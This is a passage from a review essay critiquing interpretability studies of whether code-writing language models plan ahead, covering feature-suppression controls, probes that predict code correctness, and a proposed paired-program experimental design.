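The obvious control is to suppress the same number of unrelated features, matched in strength, and count how many programs still meet the criteria. Nainani and colleagues do not report doing this.

Tahimic and Cheng's results suggest that a control matters. They permanently removed a feature's direction from the model's weights and reran problems that the model had solved. Removing a feature linked to correct code broke 83.6% of the programs. Removing a control feature, chosen because it did not distinguish correct from incorrect programs, broke 19.0%. The planning label applies to 13 of 60 programs, or 22%. The 19.0% and 22% aren't directly comparable, because suppression at one position is milder than removal everywhere and the planning criteria require more than a broken program. But the planning test also gives each program many chances to qualify,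 with different tokens, groups and strengths, and without a control nobody knows how many programs would qualify by chance.

Suppressing whole groups adds to the risk. If a group's 50 directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, suppressing them together at strength 80 moves the activations by 80 × √50, or about 566. For comparison, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of 772 in layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

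They also found that suppressing several features together can do harm even when suppressing each one alone does not. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing three features together sometimes filled answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, with placeholder text. By a strict count, this happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they suppressed random directions that distorted the activations equally. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, though the outputs went wrong in different ways. Random directions are therefore too lenient a control for group suppression. A fairer control would suppress equally large groups of real features that encode other tokens, and would also suppress the supposed planning group in unrelated programs.

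Nainani and colleagues suggest filtering out nonsense automatically by looking for repetition and improbable text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors of loops and abnormal length did not flag some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. For code, it would be more informative to check whether the altered program still runs and whether it solves a recognisable task, as the loop for the largest digit does.

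### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 labelled problems to the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24, all six would have been planning problems only 1.3% of the time, so the gap is probably not due to chance. A likelier explanation is that problems whose solutions seem to need a plan are harder for a weaker model.

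The researchers also found planning features in the base model. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans the base model already had. This conclusion depends on the features being labeled correctly, and this is the example with the impossible feature at "find". Still, damage from the suppression is a less likely explanation for a corrected answer than it would be for a failure.

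### Predicting whether code will work

Two studies from 2026 used probes to predict how well a model's future code would do. Both report AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B and trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of each prompt. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842.

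In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied models that work on real software over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. They collected 22,714 runs by two open models, with a median of 52 steps. For each number of steps ahead, a separate probe predicted whether the program would pass all its tests at that point. The table gives approximate AUCs for one model, Laguna-XS.2, on two benchmarks.

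| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues describe this as a planning horizon of about 25 steps. But the median run contained only two edits, and a program's status can't change between edits. So the status 25 steps later is often the same as the present status, which the probe can already read. The probe could also be detecting that a problem is easy. That stays true throughout the run, so it would explain why the AUC levels off above 0.5. The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels, but this doesn't rule out either explanation. A stricter test would use only the steps after which the status changes, and would compare successful and failed runs on the same problem. The researchers had up to ten runs per problem.

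Difficulty could explain Di Cicco's result too, since the problems range from easy to hard. Neither study changed the activations, a limitation Silva and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. The probes also predict whether the code will work, not what it will contain, so they can't show that an early token served a later one.

### Paired programs

A better test would use problems that have two correct programs differing at an early token, and would add a requirement that makes one of them fail later. Many problems can be solved by more than one program. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026) lists several tasks, such as finding a shortest path, for which different algorithms give the same output. Researchers could collect both programs with prompts like those in *DivAlgo* (2026), which ask a model to solve the same problem with one prescribed method and then with another.

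In one proposed design, the model completes code that returns the largest number in a list. The prompt supplies the code up to `best =`, and the model can continue with `0` or with `numbers[0]`, the first number in the list. The same loop follows either choice and replaces `best` whenever it reaches a larger number.

| Requirement | `best = 0` | `best = numbers[0]` |
|---|---|---|
| never empty, no negative numbers | passes | passes |
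| never empty, possibly all negative | fails | passes |
| possibly empty (return 0), no negative numbers | passes | crashes |

The first row measures the model's habit. The other two show whether it departs from that habit when the later loop would fail.

The wording could still reveal the answer, because "negative" may suggest `numbers[0]` by association and "return 0" contains the 0. The designer can prevent this by making the answer depend on two conditions: whether all the numbers lie between 0 and 100 or between −100 and 0, and whether the function returns the largest or the smallest. `best` has to start at one end of the range.

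| Range | Correct start for the largest | Correct start for the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 |
| −100 to 0 | −100 | 0 |

If the function starts at the wrong end, it returns that end whatever the list contains. A rule that uses only one of the two conditions to choose between 0 and the other end is right half the time.

A model could still pass by remembering that a search for the largest number starts at the low end, without representing the loop. Ruling that out requires an intervention, preferably on a problem whose prompt leaves the choice of program open. For example, the model might have to write a program that finds the shortest route through a network of equally long roads. It could begin with `import heapq` and later call `heappop`, or begin with `from collections import deque` and later call `popleft`. The prompt mentions neither option, so a feature for `heappop`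 at the end of the prompt can't be a record of the prompt's wording.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models also keep information about correct continuations they don't use, so finding such a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. The designer therefore suppresses the feature on prompts where the model would have used `heapq`. If the feature was part of a plan, the model should switch to the other program. That program still passes the tests, so the switch is hard to mistake for damage, whereas a closing bracket in place of a comma could easily be damage. The designer then repeats the suppression with `import heapq` already written. If the model still calls `heappop` as usual, the feature affected only the import. If it avoids `heappop`, the feature also influenced the later step directly.
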